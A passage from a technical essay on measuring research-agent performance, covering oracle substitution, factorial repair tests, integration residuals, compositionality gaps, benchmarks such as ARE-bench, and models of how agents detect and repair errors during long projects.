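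The most direct evidence of a loss between stagewise and end-to-end runs is still Jiang and colleagues' comparison, which covers a single task. AstaBench doesn't allow this comparison because its component tests and projects use different problems. Asta v0, the best agent in the 2025 results, scored 33 on data analysis and 69 on end-to-end discovery. The two scores measure different work on different scales, so the gap doesn't show that whole projects are easier than analysing data.

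## Finding the bottleneck by replacing one component with a perfect one

A low full completion rate doesn't identify the stage that is responsible for it. Grading the stages separately doesn't settle the matter, because some errors do no harm later and others ruin everything that follows. *Oracle substitution* is a more direct test. The testers replace one stage's output with one that they know to be correct, and measure how much the final result improves. (In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary component that always gives the right answer.)

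### Measuring what a stage costs

To find out what poor designs cost in the duplicates project, testers would:

1. Run the agent through all six stages of many similar projects, save every output and score the final results.
2. Replace the agent's design in each project with one that experts have checked.
3. Rerun implementation, running, analysis and writing from the new design.
4. Score the new results and subtract the old score.

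The testers also have to decide what to rerun. Running the agent's existing code on the corrected inputs keeps everything else fixed. If the agent instead works again from the corrected inputs, it may write different code, which is closer to what would happen if it became better at design.

Deleting a stage, as in an ablation, shows how much the project depends on having that stage at all, while replacing it with a perfect one shows how much its errors reduce end-to-end performance. Deleting implementation would lower the multiplicative model's prediction from 0.388 to zero, because there is no project without an implementation. Making implementation perfect would raise the prediction by only 0.020.

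The table gives the predicted end-to-end rates when one stage at a time becomes perfect.

| Stage made perfect | Product | Gain | Weakest link | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Question | 0.431 | 0.043 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Design | 0.485 | 0.097 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Implementation | 0.408 | 0.020 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Running | 0.431 | 0.043 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Analysis | 0.554 | 0.166 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
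| Writing | 0.431 | 0.043 | 0.70 | 0 |

Under the weakest-link rule, repairing any stage except analysis gains nothing, because every project that the repair could save still fails at analysis.

Substitution can therefore help tell the two rules apart. Perfect designs would raise the number of sound projects by a quarter under the multiplicative rule and leave it unchanged under the weakest-link rule. But a quarter more is only about four extra successes in 40 projects, and reruns also vary by chance, so the test would have to be fairly large.

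### Correct inputs in a fly-behaviour analysis

Horstmann and colleagues tried this on their fly-behaviour pipeline. In the underlying experiments, biologists use light to alter the activity of chosen neurons and film how the flies walk. The analysis has seven stages:

1. Body tracking follows each fly through the video.
2. Registration converts the flies' positions to a common coordinate system.
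3. Keypoint tracking locates 21 points on each fly's body.
4. Feature computation calculates quantities such as velocity from equations in the prompt.
5. Walking classification picks out the frames in which a fly walks forward.
6. Gait segmentation works out when each leg is on the ground.
7. Statistical comparison tests, for ten genetic lines of flies, whether the light changed how long the legs stay on the ground.

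The agents developed their code on a small part of the data, usually 3 of 44 videos, and the testers ran the code on the full dataset. For most stages, a trial passed if the code came close enough to a scientist's solution in at least 95% of the test cases. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, each in its developer's scaffold (Claude Code or Codex) and in an independent one, Terminus-2.

When the agents worked on one stage at a time, nearly every trial passed feature computation and walking classification. Most passed registration and keypoint tracking, though Terminus-2 with GPT-5.4 never did. No agent passed body tracking, for which the prompt gave no labelled examples and no measure of success. Only Terminus-2 with Opus 4.6 ever passed gait segmentation. When Horstmann and colleagues doubled the tolerances, 92% of the verdicts stayed the same, so the verdicts don't depend much on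 the exact tolerances chosen.

Claude Code and Codex also attempted the whole pipeline with instructions for every stage. Horstmann and colleagues then fed correct data into the resulting pipelines, replacing only the body tracking in one test and all of the final stage's inputs in the other. The final stage's score is the share of the ten lines for which the agent reached the same statistical verdicts as the scientist, averaged over three trials. A trial passed only if all ten were right.

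| What the final stage worked from | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own outputs | 0.467 (0 of 3 passed) | 0.300 (0 of 3) |
| Correct body tracking, otherwise its own outputs | 0.533 (0 of 3) | 0.333 (0 of 3) |
| Correct outputs from all earlier stages | 0.933 (2 of 3) | 0.833 (1 of 3) |
| Correct inputs, as a separate task | 1.000 (3 of 3) | 0.733 (1 of 3) |

Body tracking had by far the worst stage score, yet correcting it alone made almost no difference. Correcting everything before the final stage doubled Claude Code's score and nearly tripled Codex's. So most of the loss comes from errors in the earlier stages, but not from body tracking alone.

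Horstmann and colleagues attribute Claude Code's remaining gap, from 0.933 to 1.000, to weaknesses in its code for the final stage. That may be right, but the gap amounts to two wrong lines in a single trial. Codex did no worse with correct inputs than on the separate task, where its three scores varied widely.

The end-to-end scores are also worse than they look. Over twelve end-to-end trials, including six with the minimal prompt, the agents detected only 1 of 48 real effects. That is four real effects per trial, so an agent that reported no effect for any line would agree with the scientist on about six lines in ten. Scores of 0.3 to 0.5 therefore don't show that the agents got partway to the answer.

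The two substitutions don't show which stage between body tracking and the final comparison lowered performance. Gait segmentation is a likely candidate because, even with correct body tracking, it scored 0.247 for Claude Code and 0.300 for Codex, on a scale where 1 is a pass. Replacing only gait segmentation would have been a useful third test.

### Stages that got worse inside the project

Bad inputs from earlier stages can't explain everything that went wrong. Horstmann and colleagues graded registration, keypoint tracking and walking classification in ways that didn't depend on the agent's earlier outputs, for example by testing the keypoint model on held-out images. All three stages still did worse inside the whole project than on their own.

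| Trials passed, of 3 | Claude Code, stage alone | Claude Code, whole project | Codex, stage alone | Codex, whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Keypoint tracking | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Walking classification | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In total, the agents passed 16 of 18 trials when they worked on these stages alone and 5 of 18 in the whole project.

Some of the failures were formatting errors. When the agents did the whole project, nearly half of the keypoint and walking models they submitted broke the interface specified in the prompt, so the testers couldn't evaluate them. The agents made no such errors when they did the stages separately, with the same specification in the prompts. A person could probably fix such a file quickly, so this part of the decline is less worrying than a loss of scientific skill.

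The agents also settled for simpler solutions. Claude Code trained its keypoint networks for fewer passes through the data. Codex left out data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), which it had used every time it worked on keypoint tracking alone. The walking classifiers lacked features summarising a fly's movement over several frames, although every submission for the classifier alone had included them. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the agents had trouble managing a long task and retrieving instructions from a long prompt.

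Oracle substitution can't find the cause of this kind of loss because the loss doesn't come from the agent's inputs. The loss belongs to the integration residual, the part of the end-to-end result that the component scores don't predict.

These results come from one pipeline, with three trials per condition and models from early 2026. Newer models may make fewer formatting errors. The study has an unusually strong standard of correctness, but it still needed repairs. When agents kept failing registration on certain videos, Horstmann and colleagues found that their reference solution had flipped the coordinates. They also found errors in the scientists' feature definitions that had survived several rounds of peer review. An oracle for experimental design would be even harder to check, because a question can have many good designs.

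### When a repair changes nothing

A large gain is good evidence that the replaced stage was limiting the project. If there is no gain, the stage may be fine, or the agent may have ignored or spoiled the corrected output at a later stage. Suppose the testers give the agent the experts' design for the duplicates project, which includes a control of equal size, but the agent's code never trains the control model. The final result doesn't improve, so the agent's own design looks as good as the experts'.

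Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, found a case of this in a financial system. The system contains no language model, so its numbers are not evidence about research agents, but it shows how the method can mislead. Each month, the system adjusts a portfolio in a simulated market that switches between boom, stagnation and crisis. A detector estimates the current state of the market, a generator produces possible future returns for that state, and an allocator chooses the portfolio. Because the market is simulated, Alzahrani always knows its true state.

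The detector was poor, recognising at most 54% of crises and only 7% when extreme returns were common. Yet giving the generator the true state raised the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) by only 0.041, with a 95% interval of ±0.153. The generator was making poor use of the information. Even with the true state, its scenarios reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between boom and crisis.

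When Alzahrani bypassed the generator and gave the allocator clean historical scenarios for the true state, the ratio rose from 0.465 to 1.141, so the generator is a bottleneck. We still don't know whether the detector matters, because nobody has tested a better detector together with a better generator. Alzahrani therefore records the detector's result as "unresolved", and does the same for any replacement whose effect a later component could have masked.

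The final score can also be too coarse to show an improvement. With perfect knowledge of the market's state, a policy that could only switch between two fixed portfolios gained 0.07 ± 0.08 over a policy without that knowledge, while one that could choose a different portfolio for each state gained 0.28 ± 0.08. In the duplicates project, if the score depended only on whether removing duplicates helped, a design that also measured how much it helped would not score higher.

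A more encouraging explanation for a small gain is that later stages already make up for the error. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, ran the reverse of oracle substitution by putting a wrong output into the first of four stages that solve arithmetic word problems. When each stage could see only the previous stage's message, the error cut the accuracy of one small open model, Qwen3-14B, from 57% to 21%. When the later stages could also see the original problem, accuracy with the error was 60%.

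How much a bad stage harms the final result therefore depends partly on what information the later stages have. In the duplicates project, an agent that rereads the documents during analysis may discover that the filter missed some copies, but an agent that sees only a table of accuracies can't. A null result can also occur because a model's score has little room to fall. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model that Bu and colleagues tested, solved only 20% of the problems without the error, so the error had no detectable effect.

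### Repairs that work only together

Under the weakest-link rule, perfecting design alone gains nothing and perfecting analysis alone gains 0.10, but perfecting both gains 0.20. Testing one stage at a time would miss half of that joint gain. The multiplicative model shows a milder form of the same effect. The six gains from repairing one stage at a time add up to 0.413, whereas repairing all six stages would gain 0.612, so the separate gains are not shares of the total loss in either model.

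A *factorial design* deals with this by testing every combination of repairs. With two stages, the testers run four tests, repairing neither stage, only the design stage, only the analysis stage, and both. They can then divide the joint gain between the stages using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory that credits each repair with the gain it adds, averaged over every possible order of repairs.

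In the weakest-link example, design adds nothing if it is replaced before analysis and 0.10 if it is replaced after, so its Shapley value is 0.05. Analysis adds 0.10 if it is replaced first and 0.20 if it is replaced second, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to the joint gain of 0.20.

Alzahrani applied a factorial design to the generator, which passes the allocator a set of scenarios, the average returns, and the covariance (how the returns of different assets move together). Each of the three can come from the generator or from clean history, which makes eight combinations. The table compares the combination in which all three come from the generator with the other seven.

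| Taken from clean history | Gain in Sharpe ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | −0.001 | ±0.001 |
| Average returns | 0.020 | ±0.206 |
| Scenarios | 0.079 | ±0.066 |
| Average returns and covariance | 0.020 | ±0.212 |
| Scenarios and covariance | 0.079 | ±0.066 |
| Average returns and scenarios | 0.221 | ±0.160 |
| All three | 0.218 | ±0.164 |

These gains give Shapley values of about 0.139 for the scenarios, 0.080 for the average returns and nearly zero for the covariance. A developer who can make only one repair should be careful with these values, because correcting the average returns alone gains 0.020, not 0.080.

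Correcting the scenarios and the average returns together gains 0.122 more than the sum of the two separate gains. Alzahrani measures this surplus with a related statistic, the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, and estimates it at 55% of the total gain. Correcting both clearly helped in this system, but the evidence for a surplus is weak because the experiment used only six simulated markets and the interval for the surplus includes zero.

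The number of combinations in a factorial design doubles with each added component. Three components need eight combinations, and the six stages of the duplicates project need 64. The fly pipeline also has six stages before the final one, and Horstmann and colleagues tested 3 of the 64 combinations. Testers who can't run every combination could start with all the stages repaired, then put the agent's own outputs back one stage at a time. This would show how much each stage hurts the final result when the other stages no longer hide its effect.

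### Supplying ideas and plans to research agents

Several experiments on research agents in effect replace an early stage of the research, though not all were designed to. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) gave an agent ideas from leading papers and from the reports of top competitors in machine learning contests. The ideas didn't consistently improve the agent's performance, and the best agent tested closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and human solutions. This might mean that ideas weren't the problem, or equally that the agents couldn't implement a good idea when they had one.

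Supplied ideas did help in *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), where the agent writing the code could ask another model for suggestions. Specific suggestions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved the agent's results substantially. An empty suggestion did about as well as having no helper, so the benefit came from the content of the ideas rather than from pausing to ask. Sonnet's suggestions addressed the agent's current attempt, which may have made them easier to use than an idea from a paper.

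Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, supplied something closer to a complete plan. Their 19 tasks come from a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. The agent receives the program behind one record and, in most conditions, a description of the change that led to the next. Its score is the fraction of the speedup that it recovers:

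(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent's program takes 9, the score is 0.5. Agents built on models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet struggled to match the next record even with detailed hints. A good plan was not enough for those models, and much of the difficulty was in implementing it. Models have improved a great deal since, so planning and implementation may now account for different shares of the difficulty.

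Evaluators can also replace the later stage. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), skilled human researchers carried out research ideas from both people and language models. This makes the comparison of ideas fairer, because an agent's weak coding can't hide the difference between a good idea and a bad one.

Jiang and colleagues made the broadest substitution so far, giving agents correct versions of everything that came before each stage. They graded the stage itself, whereas the procedure above grades the final result. With correct inputs, scores for carrying out the experiments rose by 19.5 points for Codex, 31.4 for Claude Code and 18.9 for Kimi Code. The agents had to establish ten claims, such as that the new method beats every baseline. Over two runs of each agent and two judging models, the judges accepted 70 of 120 claims when the agents had correct inputs and 23 of 120 when they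 didn't.

The fresh workspaces and separate time limits of the stagewise runs could have raised the scores regardless of the inputs. The literature review helps check this because it comes first, so its input is the same in both modes. Its score rose by 13 points for Codex and 3 for Claude Code, and fell by 4 for Kimi Code. Fresh workspaces therefore probably don't explain most of the gain in the experiments, although they may help more in the later stages of a long project.

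A bigger problem is that the correct inputs revealed what the judges were looking for, because they included the ten claims and a plan that named the baselines. In an end-to-end run, GPT-5.6 Sol chose its own baselines, and it tested whether the method still worked with 70% of the recorded neurons when the claim required 20%. The judge rejected both the claim about baselines and the claim about neurons. An agent with the reference plan would have known which tests to run, so part of the gain comes from human guidance rather than from removing the agent's earlier mistakes.

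## Integration as an ability of its own

In the fly-behaviour pipeline, agents did worse on some stages when working through the whole project than when doing those stages alone, for reasons that correct inputs couldn't fix. One possible explanation is weak *integration skill*, the ability to make separately mastered steps work together in one project. The usual evidence for such a weakness is an *integration residual*, the measured end-to-end score minus the score that a stated model predicts from the component scores.

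### The residual depends on the model

Suppose a system finishes 30 of every 100 duplicates projects, or in a better case 45.

| Model | Predicted score | Residual at 0.30 | Residual at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.858 | −0.558 | −0.408 |
| Weakest-link | 0.70 | −0.40 | −0.25 |
| Multiplicative | 0.388 | −0.088 | +0.062 |

At 0.45, two forecasters could look at the same results and disagree about whether the system is good or bad at integration. The weakest-link residual is especially uninformative because it can't be positive if every stage is necessary and the component rates carry over. In that case, a chain never succeeds more often than its weakest stage (the "serial law" in *Odds Law* (2026)).

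Even the shortfall of 0.088 might reflect only how the failures are spread across projects. Only a score below the lower Fréchet bound of 0.15 would prove that performance on the stages was worse inside the project than when tested separately, or that the list of stages was incomplete.

The scoring method can also produce a residual. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the example of a model that has two attempts and solves each of two problems half the time. On separate tests, it solves each problem at least once with probability 0.75, and the product of these two scores is 0.5625. If a single attempt has to solve both problems, the probability that at least one of the two attempts succeeds is 0.4375. The model is equally good at each problem in both settings, so the residual of −0.125 comes entirely from counting the best of several attempts.

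### What joining steps involves

Integration skill has at least five parts that testers can observe:

1. Splitting a goal into steps. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a list of intermediate steps for 35 mathematics problems that it had failed in a first screening. Its success rate per attempt rose from 10% to 38%. Steps for a different problem, or general advice to break the problem down, didn't help.
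2. Matching the output of one step to the needs of the next. In the duplicates project, the filter might list documents by identifier while the training script expects line numbers. Each program works, but together they remove the wrong documents.
3. Keeping early constraints in force. If the design calls for a control of equal size, the control has to survive later decisions to save time. The instruction drift in the shadow evaluation was a failure of this kind.
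4. Sharing out effort. *R-HORIZON* (2025) describes tests in which several problems form a chain, with each answer supplying a number for the next problem. Models spent more of their reasoning on the early problems and often stopped before they had answered them all.
5. Noticing that a late result undermines an early choice. If the filtered and unfiltered models turn out identical, the agent should suspect its filter. In the *R-HORIZON* chains, more than half the problems had no check that reached back beyond the current problem.

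A system could be good at some of these and bad at others, and a single residual wouldn't distinguish them.

### Fitting new work into an existing project

*ARE-bench*, released in November 2026, mainly tests the second and third parts. Its developers recruited researchers who had recorded sessions with AI agents, and picked 75 requests from the middle of their projects. For each request, they restored the workspace as it was at that moment, including unfinished files, outdated versions and failed attempts. The agent receives the request, the workspace and a summary of the earlier requests that still apply (about ten per task). A run passes only if it meets every item on a hidden yes-or-no checklist, which has an average of 15.6 items. Seven models each attempted every task three times.

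| Model | Checklist items met | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.2% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.5% | 37.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 86.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 85.3% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 25.8% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash met 93% of the completeness items, which check whether the required work is there, but only 40% of its runs passed. Correctness was the main problem. The model met every completeness item in 83% of runs, but every correctness item in only 47%.

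If items failed independently, GPT-6.1-Sol would pass about 31% of tasks (0.927 to the power 15.6). It passed more than twice as many, so its residual under the product rule is positive, and the gap between the two columns is not in itself a sign of poor integration. Failures were concentrated in the same runs, probably because some tasks are harder and because several items can check the same piece of work.

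Better evidence comes from regrading the same runs with a shorter checklist. Three models passed about 69% of runs when the checklist covered only the current request and general professional norms. The developers then added requirements from earlier requests or from the project's own papers, code and results.

| Model | Current request and norms | With inherited requirements | Share of passing runs that now fail |
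|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% | 54% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% | 59% |

Adding items to a checklist can only lower the pass rate, so some of the fall comes from the added length alone. But the three models were level on the shorter checklist and up to 11.6 points apart on the longer one, so the inherited requirements measure something on which models differ.

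In one task, a researcher's program for matching photographs to a three-dimensional scene had stopped learning, and the agent had to get training going again while keeping to a published method. Two runs succeeded in restarting it. One met all 20 items. The other met 16, because it had changed the method along the way, for instance by putting the square of a distance where the paper uses the distance itself. A component test of debugging would probably have passed both, although only one of them was still running the researcher's experiment. (Nobody measured whether the changes made the final program less accurate.)

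*ARE-bench* can't show whether an agent overlooked an inherited requirement or tried to meet it and failed. Separating the two would require a second version of each task, with every requirement spelled out in a clean workspace. The strict pass rates also depend on the judging model. Two other judges agreed with each other on 93% of verdicts, but the same judge was more lenient in nine tenths of their disagreements. GPT-6.1-Sol ran in a different scaffold from the other models, which may account for part of its lead. Since each task is a single request, the benchmark doesn't measure how well an agent plans a project from the beginning.

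### The compositionality gap

The idea that a model can have each component skill and still fail the full task predates research agents. Press and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 models questions that required combining two facts about celebrities or encyclopaedic topics, and also asked for each fact separately. Their *compositionality gap* is how often a model fails the combined question when it can answer both parts. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that the gap didn't shrink as GPT-3 models grew, because larger models improved faster on single facts than on combining them.

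The gap covers only questions whose parts the model got right, so it needs no assumption about independence between the parts. It does assume that a model has mastered a part if it answers it correctly once. If a model gets each part right 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent, it will fail 36% of combined questions even after answering both parts correctly. The gap will then be 36% even though the model has no weakness in combining.

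Later models still have the gap, but it is smaller in the larger models of a family, and smaller in reasoning models than in other models of the same generation. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the test in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, using tasks such as giving the birth year of a book's author.

| Models compared | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
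| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini (reasoning model) | 49% → 18% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and made no difference between the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The reasoning models could write out intermediate steps before answering, which may be why they did better. Research agents can do this too, so the reasoning models' figures are more relevant here.

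Reasoning doesn't always close the gap between solving steps separately and solving them together. The questions in *AgentCoMa* (2025) combine a commonsense step with an arithmetic step. Models solved the separate steps about 80% of the time but the combined questions only 51% of the time, and the gap was as large for reasoning models as for others. Multiplying the two 80% rates gives 64%, so models did worse than the product rule predicts. People without special training had almost no gap, though different people answered the steps and the combined questions.

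### A separate ability or a new name

The best evidence that integration is a separate ability comes from training experiments. *R-HORIZON* compares versions of the small model R1-Qwen-7B trained with reinforcement learning on either single mathematics problems or chains of four.

| Further training | Single problems | Chains, average | Chains of eight from MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 20.1% | 11.8% |
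| On single problems | 74.3% | 21.3% | 8.4% |
| On chains of four | 73.7% | 43.2% | 50.6% |

The two trained versions score almost the same on single problems, but one solves twice as many chains. On chains of eight, the product rule predicts a success rate of about 70% for the version trained on single problems and 64% for the other. The residuals are −0.61 and −0.14, respectively. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for operations on data structures. Training on single operations barely improved performance on long sequences, while training on sequences improved performance on both.

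This is good evidence that component scores leave something out, but weaker evidence for a general skill of joining steps. In the *R-HORIZON* chains, most errors were ordinary mistakes within a problem, and mistakes in carrying an answer to the next problem were rare. After training on chains, the model wrote shorter answers and spread its effort more evenly, so it may mainly have learned to pace itself.

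The residual is also unstable. Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 93.7% of single problems from a 2024 mathematics contest and 69.2% of chains of five, close to the 72% expected from raising the single-problem rate to the fifth power. On the 2025 contest it solved 92.3% of single problems but only 29.2% of chains, far below the expected 67%. If the residual measured a fixed ability of the model, it shouldn't change from −0.03 to −0.38 between two editions of the same contest.

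Memory for long contexts doesn't seem to fully explain failures of integration. It may play a part in the *R-HORIZON* tests, where each model's errors tended to appear after a certain amount of text, and later for a larger model. But Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, found a loss in very short prompts. They paired school mathematics questions, and most models solved fewer pairs than the product rule predicts. An unrelated first question did little harm to the second, but models did worse when the second question needed the first one's answer, even if they had answered the first correctly. *ARE-bench* also gives agents a summary of the earlier requests, so those that break these requirements haven't simply lost track of a long conversation. Memory may still matter a great deal in projects that last for days.

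General ability explains more of the shortfall on pairs. Hosseini and colleagues compared cheap models with expensive ones from the same families. The cheap models did about as well on single questions, but their shortfall on pairs was 2 to 12 times as large. Easy component tests may not distinguish strong models from weak ones, in which case harder tests of the same components would predict the difference on pairs.

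The third sceptical explanation is that testers have left a component off the list. Wang and colleagues found that on 33% to 48% of 354 problems, six models could solve every tested step but failed the whole problem even when given all the intermediate answers. After they removed likely grading errors, the range was 24% to 37%. But they never tested the final step, which combines the intermediate answers, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. Some lists of steps also omitted a necessary one, and a step counted as mastered if the model solved it once in eight attempts. Some failures were still real. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both tested steps in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem eight times when given both answers. Another model, given the same help, solved the whole problem six times out of eight.

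A residual alone can't settle this dispute. The duplicates project has five joins between its six stages. If each join works 95% of the time, the end-to-end rate falls from 0.388 to 0.30. The arithmetic is the same whether we call that drop weak integration or five untested components, so the distinction matters only if the two descriptions lead to different predictions.

### Varying the number of joins

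*CodeWalk* (2026) comes close to a suitable experiment. Models have to work out how the running time of a program with one to ten stages grows with its input. GPT-5.6-Sol's score fell from 68.8% with one stage to 35.0% with ten, and Kimi-K3's from 63.8% to 38.8%. Multiplying the one-stage score across ten stages would put both below 3%, so these chains have a large positive residual, perhaps because the slowest stage often determines the answer and mistakes on the other stages don't change it. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 53.8% with one stage to 3.8% with two, but nearly always because it ran out of time. Each added stage brings both more work and another join, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

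A better test would keep the stages and the amount of text fixed and change only how many joins the agent makes. In the duplicates project, the agent would do all six stages in one session. At some joins it would use its own output, and at the others testers would supply a correct output in the right format. If each join works 95% of the time, the success rate should be 0.388 when the agent makes no joins, 0.35 when it makes two and 0.30 when it makes five. If the problem is instead the length of the session, removing joins should make little difference, but reminders of the early constraints should help.

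Testers would also need to measure separately how well an agent connects components, for example by giving it a working filter and a working training script to join. If those scores account for the whole residual, the sceptics are right that it came from an untested component skill. If models with equal scores on every component skill, including connecting, still differ consistently on whole projects in several fields, a separate integration ability becomes the better explanation.

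Detecting a fall from 0.388 to 0.30 with reasonable confidence would take roughly 450 projects in each condition. That is practical with chains of school mathematics problems like those in *h1* (2025), where a short adapter turns each answer into the next question's input. But it is more than ten times the number of projects in AstaBench's hardest set.

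## Detecting and repairing errors during a project

Researchers restart crashed jobs, notice suspicious results and fix mistakes in earlier code. An agent that does the same can finish a long project even if its individual steps are unreliable. The multiplicative model omits these repairs because it treats every failed step as final, so a forecast from component scores needs a repair rate as well as a success rate.

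### The repair formula

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, and the agent catches and repairs any error with probability c before the error does harm. The effective success rate per step is then

p + (1 − p)c

The table applies this to a project of 50 steps with p = 0.95.

| Share of errors repaired (c) | Effective rate per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Longest chain at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
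| 0 | 0.95 | 8% | 13 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 28% | 27 steps |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 61% | 68 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 78% | 138 steps |

Repairing 80% of errors has the same effect as making 80% fewer. But some component tests already include repair. If a coding test lets the agent run and debug its program, the score of 0.95 is the success rate after debugging, so applying c to the same errors would count the repairs twice.

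The agent has to notice an error before it can fix it. If it notices 90% of its errors and fixes half of those, c is only 0.45.

False alarms also matter, because sound steps far outnumber faulty ones. Suppose the agent repairs 80% of its errors but also "corrects" 10% of its sound steps and breaks a tenth of those, or 1% of all sound steps. These false alarms lower its chance of finishing the project from 61% to 37%. If it broke more than about 4% of its sound steps, it would do better not to check its work at all.

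### Sound, contaminated and failed projects

The formula leaves out time, although an error usually becomes more expensive the longer it goes unnoticed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, include a small model that adds it. At each step the project is in one of three states:

- Sound: nothing that the agent relies on is wrong.
- Contaminated: the project contains an error that the agent could still undo.
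- Failed: the agent can no longer undo the damage, for example because it has spent its computing budget on the wrong training runs.

At each step, a sound project becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated project becomes sound again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. A failed project stays failed. The table shows the state of the project after 100 steps, using the illustrative values q = 0.03 and b = 0.05.

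| Chance of repair per step (r) | Sound | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| 0.10 | 36% | 8% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 6% | 36% |
| 0.50 | 73% | 4% | 23% |

Only the sound projects count as successes. If an agent submits its report while the project is contaminated, the error is in the report.

In this model, contamination ends in either repair or failure, so the share of errors that the agent eventually repairs is r/(r + b), which corresponds to c in the simpler formula. Raising r from 0.05 to 0.25 shortens the average contamination from ten steps to about three and increases the share repaired from one half to five sixths.

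In the model, making fewer errors works just as well as repairing them. Halving the error rate q with no repair leaves 22% of projects sound, about the same as repairing half the errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on r, which is true if q and b stay fixed.

Late detection adds work even when the repair succeeds, because the agent has to redo every step that it built on the error. An agent with p = 0.95 makes about 2.6 errors on the way to 50 correct steps. It repeats about three steps if it finds each error immediately, but it may have to repeat 55, more than the original 50, if it finds each one 20 steps later. In the duplicates project, an agent that finds a faulty filter before training starts only has to rewrite some code. If it finds the fault during analysis, it also has to repeat the training runs, and it may not have the budget.

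### Visible and silent errors

A crashed training run produces an error message, and the agent has to deal with the crash before it can continue. Other errors don't stop any program. If some of the test questions are also in the training documents, the model scores well because it has seen the answers. If the comparison model was badly trained, the new method beats it easily. These errors are especially hard to catch because they make the result look better, so the agent has less reason to look for a fault.

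Repair rates therefore probably differ widely between project stages. In the duplicates project, repairing every failure in implementation and running would raise the end-to-end rate from 0.388 to 0.454. Repairing only half the failures in design and analysis would raise it to 0.530, but those failures are more often silent.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how agents handle tool faults that do and don't produce an error message. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files or booking travel, in 1,920 trials. Most trials included one faulty tool call: the call timed out, the tool was missing, a parameter had a new name, or the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. Only the wrong values came without an error message.

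Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, so much of the 58.8% may not be real detection. Not all of the 26.8% are false alarms, since the tasks themselves produce some genuine error messages. Instructing agents to check each result made no difference to detection.

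Reasoning models did no better overall than ordinary models from the same families. They noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often.

A language model labeled whether the agent had noticed the fault, based only on the tool call, the result and the agent's next message. An agent that became suspicious two steps later would therefore count as having missed it. On 92 trials that Kraishan also coded by hand, the model's labels matched the hand-coded ones 86% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This uncertainty is tolerable for a gap of 32 points but not for small differences between models.

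### An agent's own mistakes in its history

The three-state model assumes that an error doesn't make the next one more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. A language model receives a list of words, each with a number. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of those tested without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

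To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the new number correctly to the total it already had, so an inherited wrong total didn't count as a new mistake. The more errors the history contained, the more new mistakes the model made, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

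Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their earlier answers were all correct, but got less accurate as more of those answers were wrong. The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewards correct answers, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern. Their input also leaves out their earlier reasoning, and they didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Asking the other models to verify their answers helped only partly.

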